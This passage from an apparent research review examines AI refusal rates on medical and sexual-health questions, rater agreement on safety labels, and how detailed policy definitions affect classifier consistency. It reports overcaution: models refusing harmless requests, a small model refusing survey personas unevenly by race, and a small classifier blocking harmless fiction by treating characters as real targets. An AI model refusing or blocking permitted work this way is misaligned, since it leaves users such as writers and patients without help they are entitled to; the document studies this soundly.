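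*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) also labelled whole conversations but gave each one two labels. One recorded whether the user tried to cause harm or obtain harmful material, and the other recorded whether harmful material appeared. Using two labels would help with roleplay because it distinguishes a user who asked for an explicit scene from one who got it without asking.

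### Refusing harmless requests

The midwife and the romance writer worry instead that the model will turn them away. Models now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) counted outright refusals across nine languages, with 400 answers per model in each. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's rate was higher in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%). The questions covered medicine in general, and models might refuse questions about sexual health more often. The count also excluded replies that declined but still gave some information, so a vague answer about sex after childbirth would not have counted as a refusal.

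A small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse on a related subject. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked it to answer a survey about abortion as 627 different women, and it refused for between 8% and 10% of them, depending on the run. In some refusals it objected to promoting abortion, in others it objected to answer options that might stigmatise women who had had one, and in others it said the request involved a minor. It refused for 8% of the white women but for 75% of those whose race was listed as "Other", a distinction that no sensible policy on sexual content would make.

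*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) examines answers to sexual health questions in Nepali. Four experts graded the answers, and two who graded the same sample agreed closely on accuracy. But the researchers removed invalid responses before grading, so the grades measure only the quality of the remaining answers, not how often people got no valid answer.

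None of these studies tested literary requests, and Lai's sunset example is a poor substitute for a chapter of a novel. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the governess case because it found that models wrongly refused requests they had mistaken for attempts to groom children.

When a refusal is wrong, an explanation helps the user to rephrase the request or complain. For example, a novelist who is told "I can't continue because the character's age is unclear" can clarify the age. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their refusals more and give reasons.

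### Do people agree with one another?

Human raters produce many of the labels that developers use to train and test models, so their disagreements limit how consistent a model can appear. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Majumdar and colleagues reached 0.81 when two of them sorted Bluesky posts into safe and unsafe. Yin and colleagues' raters reached only 0.53 when they placed 200 replies on the severity scale. Their agreement was 0.67 on a similar measure that counts near misses as smaller disagreements, so raters probably often differed by only one level.

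Raters agree less on borderline material, even when they have the relevant rule in front of them. *BabelSafe* (2026) covered 13 language settings and found that individual raters matched the benchmark's label 88% of the time on simple requests, but 73% of the time on replies written to fall close to the line. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), annotators agreed on 97% of the items about sexual material involving minors. The two tests differed in too many ways for a close comparison, but it makes sense that people agree more about material that nearly every policy forbids than about borderline material.

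Some disagreement would remain even if every rater understood the rule. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) examines 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a reply as unsafe because the user's message was offensive. Others disagreed about questions the instructions left open, such as whether it is enough for a chatbot to change the subject. What raters considered unsafe also varied systematically with age and education. A majority vote hides such differences, much as a single community standard does.

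### Unclear rules and misapplied ones

If two models disagree about the governess, the rule may be unclear, or one model may have misapplied a clear rule. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, tested the first explanation by having several models label the same real ChatGPT conversations, first with a one-paragraph definition and then with a detailed document that settled many borderline cases (over 300 lines for harassment). GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 conversations when given the paragraph, and in 1.5 of every 1,000 when given the long document.

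That is strong evidence that short definitions cause much of the disagreement between capable models. It does not show that the models were right, since two models can share a misreading. The researchers tested only harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The short definition already worked well for hate speech, which has a fairly settled meaning. How much a longer definition would help with sexual text depends on how much the short rule leaves open. The developers' published rules leave open the age of a fictional character and the unit of assessment.

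People and models can also misapply a written standard. When three people used the detailed document on non-violent crime, they failed to agree in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. Some annotators had skipped the document's decision steps and reacted to alarming words. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, made a similar mistake. When it disagreed with Opus, it was nearly always stricter, and it sometimes treated fictional characters as real targets. A company that used such a model to filter roleplay could block harmless stories even if its policy was excellent.

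The evidence therefore suggests that unclear rules are the main cause of inconsistency when a strong model has only a sentence or a paragraph of policy to work from, which is roughly what the published policies on sexual text provide. Misapplication matters more when the policy is long or the classifier is small. SafePyramid's results for gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that adding rules can make misapplication worse. Checking one rule at a time reduces the problem, but a service with 29 rules would have to run 29 checks on every reply.
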